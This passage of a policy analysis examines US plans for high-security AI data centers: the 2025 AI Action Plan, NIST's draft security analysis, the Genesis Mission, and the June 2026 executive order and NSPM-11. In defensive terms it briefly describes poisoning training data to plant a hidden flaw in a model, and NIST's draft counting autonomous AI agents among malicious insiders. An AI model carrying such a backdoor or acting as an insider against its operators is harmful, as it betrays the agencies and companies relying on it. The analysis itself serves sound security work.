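The announcement doesn't mention the security terms, so it gives no evidence that Trump objected to them. They may have been dropped only because they were in the same order as the climate rules. The administration made its own proposal for high-security data centers in the AI Action Plan it released that day.

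## High-security data centers in the July 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, gave high-security data centers one paragraph and two recommended actions. The paragraph describes an attacker about as strong as the one RAND's SL5 is meant to stop, but it concerns data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. The administration also promised new technical standards. By December 2026, NIST had published a draft analysis to prepare for them, but there was no sign of a public standard.

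### What the administration promised

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) includes an item headed "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". According to the plan, AI is already well suited to processing raw intelligence and could become far more capable, so agencies will probably use it with some of the government's most sensitive data. The data centers where they deploy it must therefore be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

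The US-China Commission's recommendation named no attacker, and Biden's order on federal sites mentioned only "adversaries". The Action Plan's wording is much closer to RAND's SL5. "Capable" matches the skill of RAND's attacker, and "determined" roughly matches the priority a state gives the operation.

RAND was more cautious about the defense, though, and in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The White House wrote that the data centers "must" be resistant but did not define resistance or explain how anyone would test it, so a building that delays a foreign intelligence service by a week could count as resistant.

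The first recommended action is to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including its AI testing center, CAISI, would lead the work with industry. They could also bring in federally funded research centers, private institutes that work for the government under long-term contracts, several of which are run by RAND.

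The plan gives no one on this list the final say. Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department would have chosen the standards after consulting the others, so it would clearly have been responsible if the standards were late.

The second action is to get agencies to use more classified compute for AI. An agency could do this by renting more capacity in an accredited cloud such as Microsoft's Azure Government Secret. But accreditation for Secret data doesn't show that a cloud could stop a top state hacking team from stealing a model's weights.

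Despite the heading, neither action involves building anything. Agencies could complete both without a single new data center.

### Whether commercial training is covered

The security requirement applies to data centers where models "are deployed", which normally means where finished models run. It also appears under a heading about military and intelligence use, so the natural reading is that it excludes the commercial data centers where companies train the same models.

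If a company trains a model on an ordinary commercial cluster in Texas and then installs a copy in a highly secure intelligence data center, the requirement protects only that copy and the secret files analysts give it. A spy could still steal the weights from the Texas cluster. A saboteur could also poison the training data there to plant a hidden flaw, which the copy in the secure data center would then contain.

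The recommended action doesn't limit "high-security AI data centers" to the military, so a company could also follow the finished standards at a training site. But the White House didn't ask any company to do so or offer a reward for it.

| Fact | The Action Plan's item on high-security data centers |
|---|---|
| Government's role | Write standards with industry; use more classified compute |
| Facilities covered | Data centers that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies |
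| Attacker assumed | The most determined and capable states |
| Isolation | No requirement |
| Staff | No provisions |
| Binding force | None in law; a presidential endorsement that agencies have reason to follow |
| Money and deadlines | None |

### The plan's other security items

A separate item on protecting "commercial and government AI innovations" recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading American developers so that companies can protect themselves against hackers, insiders and other threats. This is the part of the plan closest to what advocates of secure training wanted, because it concerns the companies' own secrets. But it doesn't mention model weights or specify a level of protection, and a company could decline the help. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had offered companies similar help.

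The Action Plan also calls for the Defense Department to sign agreements with cloud companies and other operators that give it priority access to their computers in a national emergency. The US-China Commission had wanted the Pentagon to have priority too, but through DX ratings, which suppliers generally have to accept, rather than through contracts signed in advance.

The plan's provision for emergency access to commercial computing could undercut its item on high-security data centers. In a major war, the Pentagon would move urgent work onto commercial machines just when foreign states had the most reason to attack them, yet the plan doesn't require those machines to meet the new security standards. The access agreements could require this, but cloud companies would have to rebuild their data centers years before a war to comply.

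The plan also includes "security guardrails" for building data centers, which mainly concern where equipment and software come from. They would keep foreign adversaries' products out of AI infrastructure, including the power and telecommunications systems that support it, and the computing itself would rely on American products. It isn't clear whether a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan would count as American.

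The same part of the plan tells agencies with a lot of land to find sites for large data centers. The only security condition near that instruction is the one on foreign technology. Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed the same day, also offers land and fast permits without requiring developers to protect their models.

In a smaller item, the plan recommends secure computing at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation for work with restricted federal data. Like the item on military data centers, this one is mainly about protecting the government's data.

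### Support for open-weight models

The administration also wants American companies to publish more model weights, which seems to conflict with protecting them. It argues that startups can use open models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and that researchers need the weights for rigorous experiments. It also sees "geostrategic value" in having the world build on American models.

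The two policies are compatible because the plan leaves the decision to publish a model to its developer. A company that keeps its weights private may still want help protecting them from theft. A company that plans to publish also needs to protect its training methods and the integrity of the model before release. Sabotage would be especially damaging if thousands of organizations later downloaded the model.

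An intelligence agency might also run an open model in a high-security data center so that its questions never leave the building. Because the weights would be available to everyone, the agency would be protecting its files and checking that nobody had altered its copy of the model.

The conflict is harder to avoid at the frontier. If an American company publishes a model nearly as good as the best private one, a rival can legally get most of what a spy could have stolen. The plan sets no threshold above which a model would be too dangerous to publish. A reader who accepts Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes will find this very hard to reconcile with the demand for protection against the strongest states. It is less of a problem for an official who sees AI mainly as an industry in which American products should win.

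### Public comments from early 2025

The plan began with an executive order in January 2025 that, according to Latham & Watkins, required the president's advisers to write a strategy for American dominance in AI. The White House then asked for public comments and received more than 10,000.

Anthropic (2025) sent its comments on March 6. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists its security requests, several of which resemble parts of the final plan. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, submitted its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) on March 14. The response focused on building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing to adapt. The Institute for Progress proposed its compute zones in its comments.

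| What the comment asked for | Nearest match in the Action Plan | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: NIST writes next-generation security standards for AI training and inference clusters | "Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" | Same task, with NIST as one of several leaders; the plan doesn't mention training |
| Anthropic: spying on adversaries' AI development becomes a top intelligence priority | "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" | Very close |
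| Anthropic: AI labs and intelligence agencies share threat information, as critical industries do | An AI information-sharing center for critical industries | Same kind of institution, but built around different members |
| Anthropic: faster security clearances for AI staff | Nothing in the items on data centers or developers | No match there |
| Institute for Progress: fast permits in exchange for stronger security | Fast permits and federal land | The benefits without most of the conditions |
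| IAPS: a council for rapid assessment of emerging threats | None, and IAPS proposed it again after the plan came out | No match |

Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's comments. "Reflect" could mean that officials used the comments or only that the two texts agree, and Anthropic benefits from looking influential in Washington.

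The similar wording is weak evidence that officials copied anyone. Before the comment period, Biden's January 2025 order had called for government security guidelines, his October 2024 memorandum had sought better intelligence on threats to AI companies, and RAND had described the attacker. An official who knew these documents could have written the item on data centers without reading the comments.

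A made-up example shows how little a common phrase proves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's comment influenced the line about standards. Influenced officials would write such a line 90% of the time, and officials who had never seen the comment would write it 60% of the time, because the idea was already around. Finding the line then raises the chance of influence from 50% to only 60%:

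0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If officials influenced by a comment would copy an unusual phrase from it 30% of the time, and other officials would invent the same phrase 1% of the time, then finding that phrase in the plan raises the chance of influence to about 97%. Nothing in the item on data centers is that distinctive. Searching thousands of comments for matches weakens the evidence further, since some will resemble the plan by accident.

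IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that NIST write a standard with CAISI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the NSA and industry, a list much like the plan's own. The government didn't adopt the name CAISI until June 2025, so IAPS must have finished the report after the comment period had closed, and possibly after the plan came out. If either document borrowed from the other, the report could have borrowed from the plan.

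Drafts of the plan would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that a sentence changed right after a meeting with a particular group. An account from one of the drafters would also be much better evidence, as would a mistake that appears in both a comment and the plan. Some of this evidence may eventually become public. The Freedom of Information Act covers the White House science office, which collected the comments, but not the National Security Council. The act lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice.

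### Reactions from policy researchers

IAPS, which had been asking for stronger AI security, published its researchers' mostly favorable responses soon after the release. Its researcher Shaun Ee welcomed the standards and thought it would be a shame to invest enormously in AI only for someone to steal or sabotage the result.

Bill Anderson-Samways wrote the most detailed response on data centers. He argued that resisting attacks by the strongest states would first require new research, especially on the security of AI chips and their supply chains, and he wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund it. Because private firms would have to build the sites, and many had little experience of defense work, he argued that the Pentagon should vet and monitor everyone involved. He also wanted a rule requiring contractors to use the secure data centers when they train, fine-tune (further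 train for a particular task) or deploy AI for military or intelligence agencies.

This would stop the saboteur in the Texas example, but it would be expensive. Agencies mostly use versions of models that companies also sell to the public. If the rule covered all the training behind a military model, a company would have to train its main commercial model at a secure site or build a separate model for the government. If it covered only the last stage of fine-tuning, the company could do most of the training as before, but earlier copies of the weights would stay exposed. Anderson-Samways didn't specify which he meant.

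Christopher Covino, also at IAPS, focused more on the item on commercial developers. He pointed out that unreleased models inside companies could help foreign adversaries. To make the item more concrete, he suggested a federal program for sharing threat information, specialist teams to run test attacks, and faster declassification of intelligence that companies need. He also thought the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency needed clearly separate roles.

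Jenny Marron worried that the plan's security items might not be carried out. The three executive orders released with the plan aimed to promote and speed up American AI, and she asked whether the security items would also get executive orders. Agencies had lost money and staff and would have to choose what to work on. Her colleagues noted that the plan mentions CAISI 17 times even though no law guaranteed the center's existence.

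### The promised standards by December 2026

In February 2026, seven months after the plan, there was still no standard written for AI data centers. That month, the Foundation for American Innovation published *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models. It found that the standards worked well for the systems they were designed for but missed some important features of AI training.

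One example is internal traffic. Ordinary data centers inspect much of the data that enters and leaves, but the chips in a training cluster exchange enormous amounts of data with each other, and there may be no practical place to inspect it. Another is the portable copies of the model that the software saves during training in case of a crash. Existing standards don't adequately cover how to protect them. The foundation suggested adapting NIST's catalog of security controls, as the SL5 draft does, instead of starting over.

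In March 2026, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* listed the data center standards among its tasks under the Action Plan. On July 22 and 23, NIST held an online workshop with a Defense Department supercomputing program. The event page, *Securing AI Data Center*, describes the workshop as part of NIST's effort to develop the standards.

The program from NIST (2026) is better evidence of the advocates' access to officials than any phrase in the plan that resembles their proposals. It lists opening remarks by an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Lisa Thiergart was due to present the SL5 draft, and a colleague was to present a version of the government's SCIF standard adapted for AI data centers. RAND was to give a talk on an "SL3 Standard", a change from 2024, when it had said its levels weren't meant as a compliance regime. CAISI's Bennett Tomlinson was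 to present a framework for the government's own standard. The people writing that standard had at least invited advocates of a strict one to speak, though this doesn't mean that NIST will adopt their proposals.

On July 27, four days after the workshop, NIST published its first draft document. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, cite the Action Plan's call for standards and describe their work as groundwork for later guidelines. They also write that AI data center security lacks established standards. Their 50 references do not include RAND's study or the SL5 draft.

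They start from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and look for ways AI data centers differ. They divide an AI data center into four zones: computing, storage, access (for users and outside systems), and management. They list threats including stolen models, poisoned data, altered firmware and malicious insiders, and they count autonomous AI agents among the insiders. Their recommendations include logging users' requests, continuously checking the identity of every user and device, and requiring human approval before a new model goes into service.

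These measures are sensible for a commercial data center but would not be nearly enough to defend against the most capable states. Guo and Tomlinson define no security levels and don't say how skilled an attacker the measures should stop. They mention limiting the rate at which data enters and leaves some high-security sites, but give no number. They say air gaps are sometimes necessary to keep training data clean and legally compliant. Their typical data center answers requests from outside users, which the SL5 draft's air gap would rule out.

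The draft also covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and staff to a related project. These topics include much of what the SL5 draft deals with first.

The draft is the first document to come out of the Action Plan's item on military and intelligence data centers, but it doesn't automatically apply to them. NIST guidelines apply to national security systems, such as those that process intelligence, only if the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. The draft's scope is otherwise broader than the Action Plan's. Guo and Tomlinson include training as well as deployment, and private companies can follow the recommendations voluntarily.

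The law firm Wiley Rein viewed the draft more favorably, writing in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that it implements the plan's call for standards. That is too strong, because the draft consists of a list of threats and general advice, which a company can't comply with. The firm also warned clients that the final version could end up in federal contracts, which is reasonable because agencies have turned voluntary NIST publications into contract terms before.

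The comment period for Guo and Tomlinson's draft ended on September 25, 2026. By early December there was no sign of a final version or of the companion work on buildings, suppliers and staff. CAISI had meanwhile become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to an October press release from NSA (2026).

A classified standard may exist. The White House listed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies first among those leading the work, and they would have good reasons not to publish how they protect their most sensitive computers. Neither the NIST draft nor the workshop program mentions one, though public documents often leave out classified work. But a classified standard would be of limited use to commercial developers, because most of their engineers and builders lack the clearances to read it.

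## The Genesis Mission and its secure computing platform

On November 24, 2025, four months after releasing the AI Action Plan, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI. He invoked the Manhattan Project, as the US-China Commission had a year earlier, but his order doesn't mention AGI, and most of its security provisions protect government data. After a year the mission had hundreds of research projects and one new AI supercomputer, far smaller than the clusters companies use for frontier training.

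### What the order set up

Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the secretary of energy responsible for the program and gives the president's science adviser general leadership. The secretary's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which combines the supercomputers of the Energy Department's national laboratories with cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories.

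Researchers would use the platform to train "scientific foundation models" (large models for a particular field) and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. In NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, a company executive gave the example of an open model that developers trained on 1.5 million physics papers, then on 100,000 papers about fusion, so that fusion researchers could ask it questions. Such a model can be very useful to a physicist even if its general ability is far below the frontier.

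The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computers, and 120 days to pick the first datasets and models. By August 21, 2026, it had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge, which required an attempt but not success. That month, GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* reported the launch of the American Science Cloud, which connects models, data and supercomputers across the laboratories. This looks like the first working version.

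The department's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, which would be hard to measure. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress says Congress should insist on concrete goals and then support the program.

### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

Trump's order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". In the launch announcement, which the National Energy Technology Laboratory republished, Energy Secretary Chris Wright placed the mission in a tradition "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission". GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science* reports that Rick Stevens, who directs computing research at Argonne National Laboratory, also compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project,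 citing global competition.

These are comparisons of urgency and ambition. The two programs have much less in common in how they work.

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build an atomic bomb | Speed up research on 33 scientific and technical challenges |
| Ownership | The Army owned the main plants and the bombs | Laboratories run the platform; companies invest in some machines and get computing time |
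| Secrecy | Nearly total | Mostly open research, with some national security work |
| Staff | About 125,000 people at the 1944 peak, many in closed towns | Research teams at 369 institutions, most with other work |
| Budget | About $2 billion, or more than $30 billion today | No money in the order; a 2027 Senate draft has $467.8 million |

Wright said the government would not design or build the biggest new machines itself, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*. That approach is closer to the commission's plan, which Michael Kuiken described as a set of contracts with industry, than to the wartime project.

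The Genesis Mission includes secret work, but it is more open than the Manhattan Project was. The mission's challenges include designing weapons systems faster, as Burt notes in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026), and the nuclear weapons laboratories take part. But the Department of Energy has also released some of the mission's software to the public, held a hackathon for more than 450 people, and promised to open parts of the platform to qualified researchers and companies.

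### Security provisions of the platform

Section 3(b) of the order requires the secretary to run the platform in line with its "national security and competitiveness mission". The secretary must follow "applicable" rules on classification and supply chain security, as well as federal cybersecurity standards and best practices. Section 5(c) requires the secretary to set "uniform and stringent" standards for outside partners' access to data, models and computers, and to establish the "highest standards of vetting" for users and collaborators.

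The wording is strong, but how much protection it requires depends on which rules are "applicable." An unclassified frontier model is subject only to the ordinary rules, not the strict ones for classified data, however valuable the model is to a foreign government.

| Provision | Effect on government data | Effect on theft of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | Keep secrets on accredited computers with cleared users | Little, unless the government classifies the model |
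| Vetting of users and partners | Keeps out people the department doesn't trust | Helps on the platform, but doesn't reach a developer's staff elsewhere |
| Supply chain security | Lowers the risk of altered equipment | Lowers the same risk for copies on the platform |
| Federal cyber standards | Give basic protection against hackers | Some help, but probably not enough against the most capable states |
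| Export-control compliance | Limits foreigners' access to sensitive technical data | Little, unless export controls cover the weights |
| Data-use and model-sharing agreements | Limit what partners do with the data | Could restrict copying of weights, if the department writes them that way |

The agreements in the last row may matter most because they determine what happens to a model trained on federal data. Suppose a company trains a biology model on restricted data at a national laboratory and wants to run it in its own cloud. The order requires the secretary to write model-sharing agreements and policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, but it doesn't specify whether the company may take the weights. If the company moves them to its cloud, the laboratory's security no longer protects them, and someone who steals them might also recover some of the restricted data, since models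 can memorize parts of their training data.

A frontier company can also take part by keeping its model weights in its own data center and answering scientists' questions from there. The platform's security then covers only what the scientists type and receive, as with the Pentagon's classified servers.

The mission's first new supercomputer, Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, gives some idea of how the department applies these rules. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, Lux uses the department's "Moderate" security controls, as does the laboratory's older Frontier supercomputer. Federal agencies rate unclassified systems as low, moderate or high impact. Lux can hold export-controlled data, and the facility plans an enhanced version of the controls for health records and certain weapons-related information.

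Biden's revoked order would have required appropriate high-impact standards for computing hardware at private frontier sites on the same department's land. The lower level is reasonable for Lux, which mainly serves scientists and isn't a frontier site. But anyone worried about RAND's top two levels of attacker wouldn't want to keep frontier weights there. The facility also reserves half of Lux's time for paying partners from the public and private sectors, a changing set of outside users that is close to the opposite of the small, isolated group in the SL5 draft.

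| Fact | The Genesis Mission order |
|---|---|
| Government's role | Run the platform, coordinate research, sign agreements with partners |
| Facilities covered | Laboratory supercomputers, cloud systems and other resources on the platform |
| Attacker assumed | None |
| Isolation | No requirement |
| Staff | "Highest standards" of vetting for users and collaborators, with no definition |
| Binding force | Binds agencies; reaches companies through their agreements |
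| Money and deadlines | No money; tasks due in 60 to 270 days, then yearly reports |

### Partners and money after one year

The mission attracted companies quickly. Power Magazine reported that the department announced agreements with 24 organizations on December 18, 2025. The department then created a consortium in May 2026. By July, Burt counted more than 340 consortium members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026) gives only about 40 participating organizations for July and about 70 by November. The two counts must measure different things, perhaps members and active contributors.

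The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. Much of the $2.5 billion is not cash. Microsoft's $60 million, for example, is $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. Credits help research teams, but the company providing them decides their dollar value.

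The government money is also less than it first appears. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies, but agencies can make such commitments from existing budgets, without new appropriations. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood calls the mission a redirection of Energy Department resources. He notes that it launched without extra funding, and he doesn't count the $293 million the department offered researchers in March 2026 as new investment.

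In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. But Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would cap funding for Genesis work across three offices at $467.8 million. In late November Congress still hadn't passed a final bill, and the laboratories were funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

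### How its computers compare with a commercial cluster

Lux went online within a year and entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14 in November 2026. It is the first of two machines in the department's $1 billion deal with the chip designer AMD, as Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. It has just over 4,000 AI chips and can do 20 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second (20 exaFLOPS) in FP8, a compact number format that suits AI training.

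Colossus, the Memphis cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful comparison because Musk gave a breakdown of its chips in July 2025. It had about 230,000, of which 30,000 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. At their rated FP8 speeds of roughly 5 petaFLOPS (5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second) for a Blackwell chip and 2 for an older one, the total is:

30,000 × 5 + 200,000 × 2 = 550,000 petaFLOPS, or 550 exaFLOPS.

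| Machine | Status | AI chips | FP8 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | Online by November 2026 | Over 4,000 | 20 exaFLOPS |
| Equinox, Argonne | Installation under way in May 2026 | 10,000 | About 50 exaFLOPS, estimated from its chips |
| Solstice, Argonne | Planned | 100,000 | Not stated |
| Colossus, Memphis | In use in July 2025 | About 230,000 | About 550 exaFLOPS |

Lux has less than 4% of the computing power that one company had 16 months earlier, and commercial clusters have grown a lot since. Commercial demand also leaves less hardware for public machines. The November 2026 TOP500 had the fewest new systems in 33 years, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects this to AI data centers taking up new hardware.

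Would Lux be big enough for frontier training at all? The mission gets half of its 3.5 million node-hours a year, and each node has eight chips. If training uses 40% of the chips' rated speed, a common sort of figure, the mission's whole share for a year comes to:

1.75 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁶ calculations.

Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report training runs above a certain size. A run of that size would take Lux a year and leave no time for the mission's other projects. At the same efficiency, Colossus as it stood in July 2025 would need a little over five days.

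Solstice could change this. Nvidia puts its speed at 5,000 exaFLOPS and calls that five times the TOP500 combined. That comparison is misleading because the TOP500 measures speed in much more precise arithmetic, which is slower. Lux, for example, scores 0.22 exaFLOPS on the list but 40 in the least precise format its operators advertise. Even if Solstice reached only a third of its advertised speed in FP8, it would still be about three times as fast as Colossus was in July 2025. But the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page describes both Solstice and Equinox as "still in early stages of development", and the department's anniversary summary credits the mission with deploying a single AI supercomputer.

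By early December 2026 there was no public sign that anyone had trained a frontier model on the platform.

### Whether this is the commission's program

The Genesis Mission resembles what the commission wanted in several ways, but the government has not presented it as an attempt to build superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense. The president announced a national AI effort in the language of a race, compared it to the Manhattan Project, and had the Department of Energy, which has nuclear weapons laboratories, sign large deals with chip and cloud companies. The department also writes that it will harness "Super Intelligence (SI)", but it uses the phrase as a new name for AI in general and applies it to software for planning the power grid.

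The commission asked for a program to race to and acquire AGI, but the Genesis Mission doesn't have that goal. The order also omits the commission's two specific measures, a DX rating for AI equipment and new authority for multiyear contracts, which only Congress can grant.

The people who run the mission describe it as a science program. Rob Neely of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls it "a new way of doing science" in *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific discovery*. Gil describes an "internet of science", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The mission's budget and machines fit that description much better than they fit the name "Manhattan Project".

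The program could still be used to train a frontier model. The order calls for a platform that supports "large-scale model training", and Solstice would be big enough for a serious attempt. Protecting the model would be harder, because Lux's controls were not designed for that and Harris and Harris reported doubts that anyone can upgrade an existing data center to do it. To keep that option open, the government would have to design the protection into Solstice before the building is finished.

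## The June 2026 executive order and national security memorandum

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to show the government their most powerful models before release. Three days later he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies and replaces Biden's NSM-25. The memorandum directs agencies to plan high-security computing facilities and to offer AI companies help with security. Neither document requires a company to protect a training cluster.

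### Why the administration changed its approach

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had mostly removed requirements for AI developers. Then in April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit hidden flaws in real software on its own. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the June order to that announcement. *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, by Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) fellows Ferren and Nguyen, also cites concern about Mythos.

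By early May, the White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its first plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A White House official still dismissed talk of an executive order as speculation. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that it would test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under new agreements.

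Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing that month after inviting top AI executives. Ferren attributes the delay to worries that the draft's 90-day review would hold American companies back in competition with China. The signed order allows up to 30 days for the review. According to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the final text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22, so the shorter review may be the main result of the delay.

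A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic seems to have influenced the memorandum more. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using it in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but kept using the company's Claude models while struggling to find a replacement.

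NSPM-11 doesn't name Anthropic, so its connection to the company is an inference, though a strong one. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from CFR, includes separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, and both make the connection. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or make major changes to it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

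### How early access to new models would work

The order's text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how capable an AI model is in cyber operations.
2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
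3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on would count.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model next.

The threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model that was very good at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

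The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit the time between that release and the public one. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 and released it widely 13 days later, on July 9. If a developer used the full 30 days for the government's review and then took as long as OpenAI did between the two releases, the public would get the model 43 days after the review began.

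Every step is voluntary for the developer. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The order clearly applies to commercial models, but its tests cover what a model can do, not where the company trained it or how well the company protected the weights. The weights may have existed for months by the time the government gets access to the model.

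### The cyber defense measures and the security of developers

Most of the order's other tasks were due by July 2. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had to prioritize defending their networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury Department had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

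The plan relies on giving defenders a powerful model several weeks before everyone else, so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have similar tools. Ferren doubts that this will work well, because fixing flaws is often harder than finding them. A water utility with no security staff may not install a fix for months, and the federal government has cut its own cybersecurity workforce. Attackers may also get similar abilities soon from models with downloadable weights.

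Funding for the order is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

The order states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but assigns no agency to protect AI developers. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This priority would cover a foreign hacker who used an AI agent to steal model weights but not an employee who copied them onto a drive by hand, although other laws would still apply to the employee.

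Section 3(b)(ii) comes closest to a rule for protecting models. It makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements would protect the model during the review, and they are needed because the review creates a new target. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could seek sensitive model details accumulated in federal systems. It also expects officials to ask participating companies more probing questions about model design and training data, and the answers could reveal training methods.

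### Secure computing in NSPM-11

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum mainly as a way to get the most advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence staff. The full text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also contains several security provisions, each with a deadline of 90 or 120 days.

| Section | Task | Due in 2026 | Commercial training or government use |
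|---|---|---|---|
| 3(d) | Issue a classified annex | September 3 | Not public |
| 4(b) | Write a roadmap for computing, including high-security facilities | September 3 | Government use |
| 4(c) | Form partnerships to help companies secure their most advanced AI | October 3 | Can include commercial training |
| 4(f) | Start exchanges of data and models between agencies | October 3 | Government use |
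| 5(e) | Write a risk strategy and baseline security practices | October 3 | Government use |
| 5(f) | Submit standard methods for testing AI, including high-security systems | October 3 | Mainly government use |

**High-security facilities.** Section 4(b) requires the president's science adviser and the budget director to draw up a roadmap for giving every national security agency enough computing power. The roadmap "should include" commissioning advanced AI facilities for future systems "operating at scale", with "appropriate" security requirements. This goes further than the Action Plan, which called only for standards and more use of classified compute. However, the roadmap is only a plan, and the facilities depend on funding from Congress.

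The Action Plan described the attacker its data centers had to resist, but NSPM-11 lets the people writing the roadmap decide which requirements are "appropriate". They could choose ordinary accreditation for secret data or something close to SL5.

It is also unclear whether anyone would train models in these facilities. The phrase "operating at scale" suggests running finished models. But section 2(b) lets agencies develop AI themselves when commercial products can't meet their security or mission needs, and they could use the new facilities for that. This is the closest the public text comes to providing for a secure government training site. The text still treats government development as an exception, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the whole frontier effort inside the project.

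**Help for companies.** Section 4(c) is the only task that directly reaches commercial developers. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, through its AI Security Center, have to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the country's most advanced AI. These may include:

- sharing intelligence about threats
- staging test attacks together
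- helping to vet staff
- doing security research that companies can't undertake alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centers
- giving technical support like that which defense contractors get.

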